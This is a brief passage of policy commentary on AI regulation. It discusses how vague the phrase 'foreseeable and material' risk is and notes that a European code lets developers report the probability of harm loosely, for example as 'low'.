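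The words "foreseeable and material" exclude risks that are merely possible, but a court would have to decide how probable a risk must be to count as material. The European code goes further and asks developers to estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. They may express the estimate as a number, a range or a position on a scale, so a developer can comply by calling the probability "low" without saying whether that means one in a hundred or one in a million.
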